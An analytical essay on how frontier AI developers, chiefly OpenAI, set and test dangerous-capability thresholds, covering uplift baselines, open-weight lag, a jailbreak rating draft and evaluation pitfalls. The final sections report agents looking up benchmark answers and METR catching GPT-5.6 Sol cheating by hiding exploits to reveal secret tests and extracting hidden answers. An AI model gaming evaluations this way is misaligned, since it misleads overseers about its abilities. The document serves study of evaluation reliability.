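Before writing a threshold, OpenAI decides whether a danger belongs among its Tracked Categories, which are currently biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, the danger must pass five tests, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework.

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
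- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario reaches the framework's minimum for severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could already bring about the outcome without frontier AI, at the same scale, at the same cost and with the same kind of attacker, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

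The fourth test is easier to pass than its name suggests. States have made biological weapons without AI, so the weapon is not new, but a novice who could make one would be a new kind of attacker. Similarly, if AI makes an attack cheaper, the attack at that price is arguably net new, and AI makes many things cheaper. The test therefore excludes little unless OpenAI also asks how large the change is.

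The measurability test is more restrictive, and it can exclude a danger because the science is immature. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats out of its main list, citing physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and the impossibility of fully studying nuclear weapons development without classified information. Neither reason shows that the harm would be small, and OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be "of substantially greater severity" than radiological ones.

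OpenAI now lists nuclear threats as a Research Category, along with long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. It studies these categories but has not set High and Critical levels for them. They still have some effect on decisions. For example, if a model reaches High in any tracked area and can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI requires the case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability.

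Persuasion was one of the four tracked areas in 2023, but OpenAI dropped it in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria. OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed, but argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Persuasion probably failed the last criterion, since an influence campaign may do its damage over years and leave time for a response. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that society must do part of the work but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He notes that the first version of the framework had a Critical level for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their natural interest.

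A year later, a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, listed harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, as a systemic risk. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. The two documents are formally consistent because they serve different purposes, but the change shows that a company can remove a danger from its list even if the danger is no less serious.

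### High and Critical

A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to such harm, with "no ready precedent". In biology, High corresponds to more frequent attacks with known biological agents, and Critical to a highly dangerous threat that nobody has faced before. The levels differ in the kind of danger, so a model does not reach Critical simply by scoring higher on the tests for High.

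A model can meet the Critical threshold for biology in either of two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The second is to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment. The second route includes existing regulated biological agents, so the model does not have to invent anything. In terms of the table above, the first route changes who gets help and what they make, while the second changes the human involvement.

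Only the self-improvement category has a threshold with a definite multiple. One way for a model to reach Critical is to cut the time needed for a generation's worth of AI progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Such a threshold is easier to check, but nobody can confirm it until those months have passed. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and offers an alternative that could come sooner, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but that phrase is again vague.

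### What each level requires

At the High threshold, OpenAI commits to "robust and effective safeguards" before it releases a model, and to suitable security while it develops one. High capability in biology or cybersecurity requires protection against theft and against misuse by outsiders. Before using a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls.

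OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the evidence in two reports. The Capabilities Report describes what the model can do. The Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that remains. OpenAI acknowledges that this arrangement resembles Anthropic's. The group may recommend release, ask for more testing or call for stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

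At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's duties start during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It commits to halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Without that requirement, work could resume once the company had written the standard down.

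The 2025 text also predicted that OpenAI would update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later, Constantin reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, and put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI might therefore need the Critical standard before it had finished revising the rules.

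The promise to halt may also be weaker in law than it appears. California requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, not the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework's passage on mitigations rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it contains no matching promise to halt development at the top tier. The halt is therefore probably a voluntary commitment, although a company that broke it would have to explain itself in public.

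### How much harm is enough

The two OpenAI documents also set very different minimums for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. California's act uses almost the same figures but counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An accident that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would therefore meet the act's minimum but not OpenAI's 50-death figure.

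Even on the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions", the Preparedness Framework's minimums are about 40 times the legal minimum for people and 200 times the legal minimum for money. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would far exceed the legal minimum but fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

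This difference in harm has little effect on the capability thresholds. The biology sentences for Tiers 2 and 3 in one document closely match those for High and Critical in the other. OpenAI seems to have chosen recognisable steps in ability and attached them to both definitions. If it had calculated each threshold from its minimum harm, a minimum of 50 deaths should have produced a lower threshold than a minimum of thousands. The choice is defensible for biology, because a novice who can make a weapon that kills 50 people may be able to make one that kills thousands. It is harder to defend for cyberattacks, where causing billion-dollar losses may take much less ability than causing losses of hundreds of billions.

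A risk threshold also needs a probability, and a minimum harm specifies only a size. Almost any powerful tool has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths. California's act addresses this by covering only "foreseeable and material" risks. Courts can interpret that phrase, but it doesn't give testers a probability they can measure.

### Objections to self-set thresholds

Vagueness about safeguards may matter more than vague threshold terms such as "meaningful". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman calls the new version's structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to dangerous behaviour by models inside the company. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and that without this the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

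This omission matters because a company could say it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk with safeguards that stop 99% of attempts or with safeguards that stop 90%. In the earlier calculation, the first would leave five expected deaths a year and the second would leave fifty.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revised framework as setting stronger requirements for what sufficient minimisation of risk means in practice. Under the framework, staff should find a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. OpenAI may therefore have figures internally, but the framework's main text sets no overall figure that an outsider could hold the company to, and it describes its examples of safeguards as illustrative rather than a definitive checklist.

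Another objection is that developers can change their own thresholds. OpenAI called the first version of its framework a "living document", and its 2025 rewrite removed persuasion, moved nuclear threats and dropped the lower risk levels. A company that learns its test is misleading ought to replace it, but a threshold binds a developer only weakly if the developer can change it just as a model approaches it. Version numbers and change logs help outsiders notice such changes but do not prevent them.

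One clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weakening its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

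The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. In the formula above, people whom OpenAI stops could use another model. But the same clause would let several companies lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly above the least careful one. The requirement to remain more protective slows such a race but does not prevent it.

OpenAI now accepts part of this criticism. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, called for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass "successive capability thresholds". Phillips reports that they argued shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. Their argument for common rules is also an admission that competition puts pressure on voluntary ones.

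### Hazard levels set by government

In the United States, federal arrangements are still voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord AI executives signed with President Trump in September relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. In a coalition letter published that month by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories ask the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies".

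Two drafts in Congress would let developers set more of the thresholds themselves. One of them, a House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, would require developers with revenue above $500 million to write, publish, and comply with their own risk thresholds. The thresholds would become enforceable, but each company would still decide what they are.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale, although the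 bill would not require the government to wait for one. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have federal agencies set the thresholds instead of developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then check whether the safeguards matched each model's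 level.

The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the organisms it handles. A common scale would be clearly better than the present system in one respect, since one company's "High" now has no fixed relation to another's levels. It would also stop developers from revising a threshold when it becomes inconvenient.

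The comparison with nuclear material is less helpful for deciding where to set the thresholds. An inspector can weigh a stock of plutonium, and better software will not change the result. A model's abilities, however, can grow after it is rated if a customer connects new tools, and its risk can grow if the developer widens access. The agencies would therefore have to decide whether a hazard level applies to a model alone or to a model with particular tools and users, and what would trigger a new rating. They would also have to write their own versions of the five-part sentence, probably with the same arguments over what counts as meaningful help, and six months is a short time to do all of this.

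## The baseline against which added danger is measured

A novice who wants to make a poison and has no AI model can still use search engines and textbooks. A few such people would succeed anyway, so a model adds to the danger only to the extent that it improves a novice's chances. To measure the improvement, a tester has to decide what help the novice would otherwise have had. This choice of baseline can change the measured improvement severalfold, even with the same model and novices.

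### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated baseline of other help. If *p*₁ is the share who succeed with the model and *p*₀ is the share who succeed with the baseline, then

*U* = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a harmful task with the internet alone, 9% can with a rival company's existing model, and 10% can with a new model. The new model raises the success rate by five percentage points compared with the internet alone, but by only one compared with the rival's model.

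The ratio of two success rates can be misleading. The new model doubles the success rate with the internet alone, but a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% is also a doubling, and it would add only one success per 100,000 attempts. The difference between the rates is more useful for estimating harm, because it is the *s* in the earlier formula for expected deaths.

The baseline also affects whether a trial can detect any uplift. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 9% to 10%, it needs about 13,500 in each group. Researchers are unlikely to recruit 27,000 novices, so a trial against the rival's model would probably find no clear difference even if there was one.

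The 9% figure holds only if every novice can get the rival model's full help. If the rival's safeguards block nine novices in ten, and those nine use the internet instead, the average success rate is 5.4%. The new model without safeguards would then add 4.6 percentage points. A rival model therefore belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can use it.

### Three baselines in use

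| Baseline | Where it is used | What it assumes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry | The level of danger in 2021 is the right starting point | Nobody can give a test group the internet as it was in 2021 |
| The internet without AI models | Most trials of uplift in biology | People without the tested model would not use another one | The internet changes, and search engines now write AI answers |
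| Everything available now, including other models | Recent drafts for rating the severity of safeguard failures | Attackers would switch to the best alternative | The baseline rises with every release |

OpenAI's choice of 2021 excludes the chatbots that became popular from late 2022, so a rival's release cannot raise a model's baseline. For AI self-improvement, however, the company compares a model's effect with its researchers' position in 2024. Its High threshold for cybersecurity refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" without giving a year, so it is unclear whether a bottleneck still counts if a rival's model has already removed it.

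The internet-only baseline changes as the web changes. The comparison group in a 2026 trial can find AI-written guides and summaries online, so the measured uplift may shrink over the years even if the model stays the same.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes a choice between "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments". It says static standards offer consistency and clear benchmarks but could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This concern is commercial as well as safety-related, and it helps explain why developers find a moving baseline attractive.

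### The moving-baseline argument

The case for counting rivals' models has four premises:

1. A release is dangerous to the extent that it makes harm more likely than it would have been without the release.
2. Without the release, attackers would use the best alternative they could get, including rivals' models.
3. Competing developers release models of similar ability within a short time of one another, so the best alternative is nearly as good.
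4. A release needs strong safeguards only if it adds a large amount of danger by itself.

If each release is compared only with its predecessor, most releases add little and need no strong safeguards. But the same reasoning applies to every later release, so small increases can add up. Suppose the internet alone gives a 5% success rate, each new model raises the rate by one point, and the danger line is set at five points of uplift. The fifth model reaches the line if uplift is measured against the internet alone, but no model comes near it if uplift is measured against the previous model, even after twenty releases have raised the success rate to 25%.

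The small steps add up exactly. If *pᵢ* is the success rate after release *i*, then

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + … + (*pₙ* − *pₙ*₋₁) = *pₙ* − *p*₀.

Adding up the uplift from every step gives the full uplift even when the baseline moves, but no developer is responsible for that total.

Suppose that two companies offer unprotected models, and that either one raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other's, so each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds nothing. Yet the rate would fall back to 5% if both withdrew. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, because it requires judging each release alone, although the danger depends on what all the companies do.

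Rivals are also not always close behind. When two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. A model that makes such a jump can cross the threshold even when measured against a moving baseline.

Defenders of the moving baseline reasonably reply that a fixed baseline attributes to a new model danger that already exists. If anyone can already download a model that gives a 9% success rate, a new model at 9.2% adds 4.2 points compared with the internet alone, but withholding it would prevent a rise of at most 0.2 points. Strict safeguards would also inconvenience legitimate users, who may need the same ability for defence.

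Anthropic applies this reasoning to the search for software flaws. It aims to stop its model Claude Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot. If many of those models can find a flaw, the company argues, Fable should be allowed to find it too so that someone can fix it. This argument makes sense for software but is less persuasive for biological weapons, because another source of instructions brings no comparable benefit to defenders.

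A fixed baseline is better for judging how dangerous the world has become, and so when safeguards should be ready, while a moving one is better for judging what a particular refusal or delay would achieve. If a developer used only a moving baseline, its measurements would never show how much danger had accumulated.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI rates a model's ability against a fixed baseline but allows the baseline to move when it decides how strong the safeguards must be. Under the marginal-risk clause described earlier, if a rival releases a less protected model, the rating of OpenAI's own model stays the same, but the company may relax its safeguards. It may do so only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain demonstrably more protective than the rival's.

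The first condition restricts OpenAI more when its model is further ahead of its rivals' models. Suppose that anyone can use a rival's unprotected model, which gives a 9% success rate, that OpenAI's model gives 10%, and that people whom OpenAI stops turn to the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the average success rate is 9.01%. If they stop 90%, it is 9.1%, an increase so small that OpenAI could easily call it not meaningful. If OpenAI's model gave a 30% success rate instead, the same weakening of safeguards would raise the average from 9.21% to 11.1%, which would be much harder to dismiss.

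The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak when the rival has no effective safeguards, which is when the clause is most likely to apply. Almost any safeguard is then more protective, so the real limit is OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk. The duty to announce the change is more useful to outsiders, since they can at least see that OpenAI has used the clause and ask why.

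When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this judgement, so a rival's release could influence the result without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing anything.

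Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. This warning is fair, since the clause covers Critical capability, but it makes the policy sound looser than its text is. The clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not remove them, and only if the rival lacks comparable protection. The wording may change in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

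### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores how serious a jailbreak is for cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The total gives a rating from low to critical.

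Capability gain is the most important score and is measured against a moving baseline. A zero means the jailbroken model gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models or tools already provide. A three means the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails, a service that attackers can already buy. A jailbreak that let a model do the same would add little capability, but it could score higher if the attack were better than the ones for sale.

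The gain score also sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. Suppose a jailbreak scores three each for scope, deployment and discovery but zero for gain. A plain sum would give it nine points out of twelve, which looks serious, but the ceiling prevents a high rating because the attacker has gained nothing new. The floor should prevent a low rating when a jailbreak provides a large gain but is hard to find.

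On the gain scale, a score of zero is measured against outside tools, while a score of three is measured against the same model without safeguards. If an old model has become no better than free alternatives, a jailbreak that removes all its safeguards fits both scores. The ceiling rule suggests that the score should be zero, but the final version would be clearer if it addressed this case.

An earlier draft scale from Anthropic, one of the Forum's founding members, gives the example of a jailbroken model that can find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would be severe. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain and the overall rating are both zero. Anthropic notes that the model behaves the same way in both cases and only the baseline has changed.

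This is reasonable for a score meant to help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be a poor measure of how danger changes over time. If attackers' free tools improved as fast as the best models, jailbreaks could keep scoring low while attacks grew worse. The Forum warns that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the first version against different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware adds that the Forum advises against relying on that version before then.

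### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models most clearly belong in a moving baseline, because attackers can run them without safeguards and developers cannot withdraw them once released. How much danger a new closed model adds therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It based the estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, on which the gap averaged eight points. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about seven points.

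The gap in cyber ability seems somewhat wider. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated what open models can do.

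Later results do not show open models catching up. In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so comparing their figures does not show whether the gap has widened since July.

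Suppose that the success rate of an attacker using the best closed model rises by one percentage point a month, and that open models follow the same path later. With a four-month lag, a new closed model is four points above the open baseline, and with a seven-month lag it is seven points above. The model would therefore exceed a five-point threshold only with the longer lag, even though its ability is the same in both cases.

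The lag between closed and open models also limits how long safeguards on a closed model can keep an ability from attackers. AISI describes this lag as a window in which defenders can prepare, which is a good reason to apply strict safeguards even if open models will soon catch up. Once open models catch up, those safeguards prevent less harm, but the danger measured against a 2021 baseline has not fallen.

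The comparison should also include cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed model Opus 4.5 and estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28 at advertised prices. An open model released months after a closed one may therefore let an attacker make many more attempts for the same money.

Comparing models by ability alone can badly understate what an open release changes. Suppose the only capable model is closed, gives users a 10% success rate, and has safeguards that stop 99% of attempts to use it. The people it stops have only the internet, which gives them a 5% success rate, so the average is 5.05%. If another developer then publishes the weights of a model that is equally able but no better, the average rises to 10% because everyone can now use it.

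None of these figures gives a baseline for biological or chemical weapons. AISI tested only cyber ability and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. Epoch's general index doesn't measure whether a novice can finish laboratory work. A developer that wanted to count open models in a biology baseline would have to directly test how much those models help with laboratory work.

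## How tests decide whether a threshold has been crossed

Developers cannot directly test whether a model would enable a novice to make a biological weapon, because the only complete test would be to let someone make one. Testers instead give the model related tasks that are safe to run, score the results, and infer from the scores whether the model has crossed the threshold. This inference has several steps, and a mistake at any of them can lead to the wrong conclusion.

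### From a sentence to a verdict

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm, what they would have to do and how an AI model could help. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model provides critical information at five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Testing is most useful at a stage where most would-be attackers now fail, because help there could change the outcome.

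The company then needs proxy tasks, which require some of the same ability but do no harm. OpenAI's proxies include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work and exercises with tools, such as ordering materials over the internet. OpenAI assesses chemical weapons risk less directly. It gives priority to biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for chemical threats too. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology might therefore get too little attention.

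For each automated test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that signals that the model may have reached the capability threshold. For example, if laboratory specialists answer 60% of a test's troubleshooting questions correctly, the company might set the indicative threshold at 60%. It should choose the score before testing, because people who already know that the model scored 63% will find it easy to argue for 65%. The score should also be somewhat below the level of real danger. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) quotes a definition of evaluations as tests that give "early warning" before a model reaches a dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains what indicative thresholds are but doesn't give the scores, so a reader cannot tell how early the warnings would come.

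Before releasing any model the framework covers, OpenAI runs the automated tests on it. It may follow them with a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, a consultation with experts or an evaluation by an outside organisation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains why developers use both. Automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture. Uplift trials and red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour, take longer but give better evidence about real risk.

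The Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the company needs a deep dive. The group does not decide on the scores alone, because OpenAI also asks for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This lets the group discount a test that turns out to be broken, but it also means that an outsider who knew every score could not be sure of the verdict. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. A falsely low score is therefore especially dangerous, because nobody may investigate further.

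OpenAI has since added more decision points. In November 2026 it described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release to customers. A single review before release would be too late for a model that could do damage during training.

### Why a low score tells more than a high one

Most proxy tasks require some of the abilities that the harmful project requires, but not all of them. A model that fails such a task probably can't provide the dangerous help, but one that succeeds may still lack other abilities the project needs.

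Suppose that 20 models out of 100 have a dangerous ability and 19 of them score above the indicative threshold, while 32 of the other 80 also do because they have learned the textbook material. Then 19 of the 51 high scorers (37%) are dangerous, compared with one of the 49 low scorers (about 2%). OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, here 95%, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, here 37%. When the two conflict, recall matters more, because a false alarm leads to a deep dive, but a dangerous model that the test misses could go on sale without strong safeguards.

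The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to rule out a danger, which require different amounts of work and rest on different assumptions. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares the new model with an older one it considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer infers that it is safe too. This takes little work, but any mistake in the earlier judgment carries over to the new one. The method also can't show that a model more capable than all its predecessors is safe, unless the older models were safe by a wide margin.

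A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can supply one ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. If it cannot, that obstacle remains even if everyone can use the model. The assessment depends on the experts having picked the right obstacle. A threat simulation avoids that assumption by having people attempt a long, safe imitation of the attack with and without the model. It is the most expensive of these assessments, so the Forum suggests it mainly for models that cheaper assessments cannot show to be below the threshold.

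When a developer reports that it "cannot rule out" a capability, as OpenAI did about Critical cyber capability in Astra, the evidence no longer shows that the model is safe but does not conclusively show that it is dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not list "cannot rule out" among the Safety Advisory Group's possible verdicts. It commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to treat a model forecast to reach Critical with extreme caution. OpenAI also promises to halt development at the Critical threshold, but the framework does not make clear whether this applies when the evidence is inconclusive.

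OpenAI took many of the precautions that a positive finding would have called for. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company required its strictest security for work involving Astra and added monitoring whenever the model used tools. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard, although some training and evaluation continued. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because a developer that could treat "not proven" as "safe" would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

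### Bringing out the full ability

A low score is reassuring only if the testing brought out the model's full ability. In the example of 100 models, suppose only 12 of the 20 dangerous ones reach the threshold because the testing is careless. Eight of the 56 low scorers are then dangerous, so the chance that a low scorer is dangerous rises from 2% to 14%.

Elicitation is meant to prevent this. OpenAI tries to get as much out of the system as the attacker in its threat model could. Its testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a refusal could be mistaken for inability and an attacker might find a way around it. They also use the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. If the company plans to release a model's weights, testers should also fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples), since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same.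 Outside testers need similar access. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals.

Faults in a test can hide as much ability as refusals do. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs of agents' actions and collected cases from other evaluators. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. Grading errors also led to underestimates. A scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of tasks for agents, caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict marking in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, caused a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

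Kirgis and colleagues also examined tau-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They used a measure called pass^5, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five of five runs. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate performance on this measure by nearly 50%. Similar faults in a test of weapons knowledge would make a dangerous model appear safe.

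The tester's budget also affects the score. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which cybersecurity agents improved steadily with each multiplicative increase in their token limit, over several orders of magnitude. If a tester stops the agent early, the score partly reflects the tester's spending limit, and a well-funded attacker may spend more.

All of this supports OpenAI's view that any one-time result is only a lower bound. A lower bound shows that a model has at least a certain ability, so it cannot rule out a more dangerous one. The developer therefore has to leave a margin between the score and the danger threshold, and test again as scaffolds improve. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but its framework does not specify how large the margin should be.

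### What ten runs can establish

Agents are partly random, so the same model may fail a task in the morning and complete it in the afternoon. Suppose a tester has a model try to break into a practice server ten times, and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

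A model that fails all of about ten runs could still have a true success rate of about 25%, the upper bound at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 runs without a success.

Now suppose the model succeeds in three runs out of ten. The best estimate of its success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the company had set its indicative threshold at 50%, ten runs would be too few to establish whether the model had crossed it.

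An attacker who can retry cares less about the success rate per attempt than about the chance of succeeding at least once, which can be calculated with the earlier formula for repeated errors. At 30% per attempt, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is roughly 50%. The model that failed all ten runs could still be dangerous. If its true rate were 26%, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next ten attempts.

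The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. If the three successes came from ten different tasks, the model might solve the same three every time and never the other seven, so retrying would not help the attacker. Testers can check this by running each task several times and reporting the results for each task. The attacker also has to be able to keep trying. An attacker can repeatedly guess the password to a stolen file in private, but a failed break-in may alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory procedure may use up weeks and scarce materials.

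Unlike an attacker, a business usually needs an agent to work every time. If the agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, the chance of five successes in a row is about 0.2%. The agent could therefore score almost nothing on a measure like pass^5 and still be very useful to an attacker who needs only one success.

### Leaked answers and cheating agents

Scores can also be too high. If a test's problems or answers have appeared online, a model may have seen them in training, or an agent may look them up during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list cases of agents looking up answers. In capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string, agents found the string in a blog. Web-browsing agents went to the dataset that contained their test. Coding agents searched a project's version history and copied the fix its programmers later made. Private problems and a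 closed network prevent some of this, but an agent may still find a flaw in the test itself.

METR had this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person rather than how long the agent runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and estimates the length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

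METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, treating these attempts differently each time.

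| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The range is so wide partly because METR had few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so a few results on these tasks can change the estimate a lot. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

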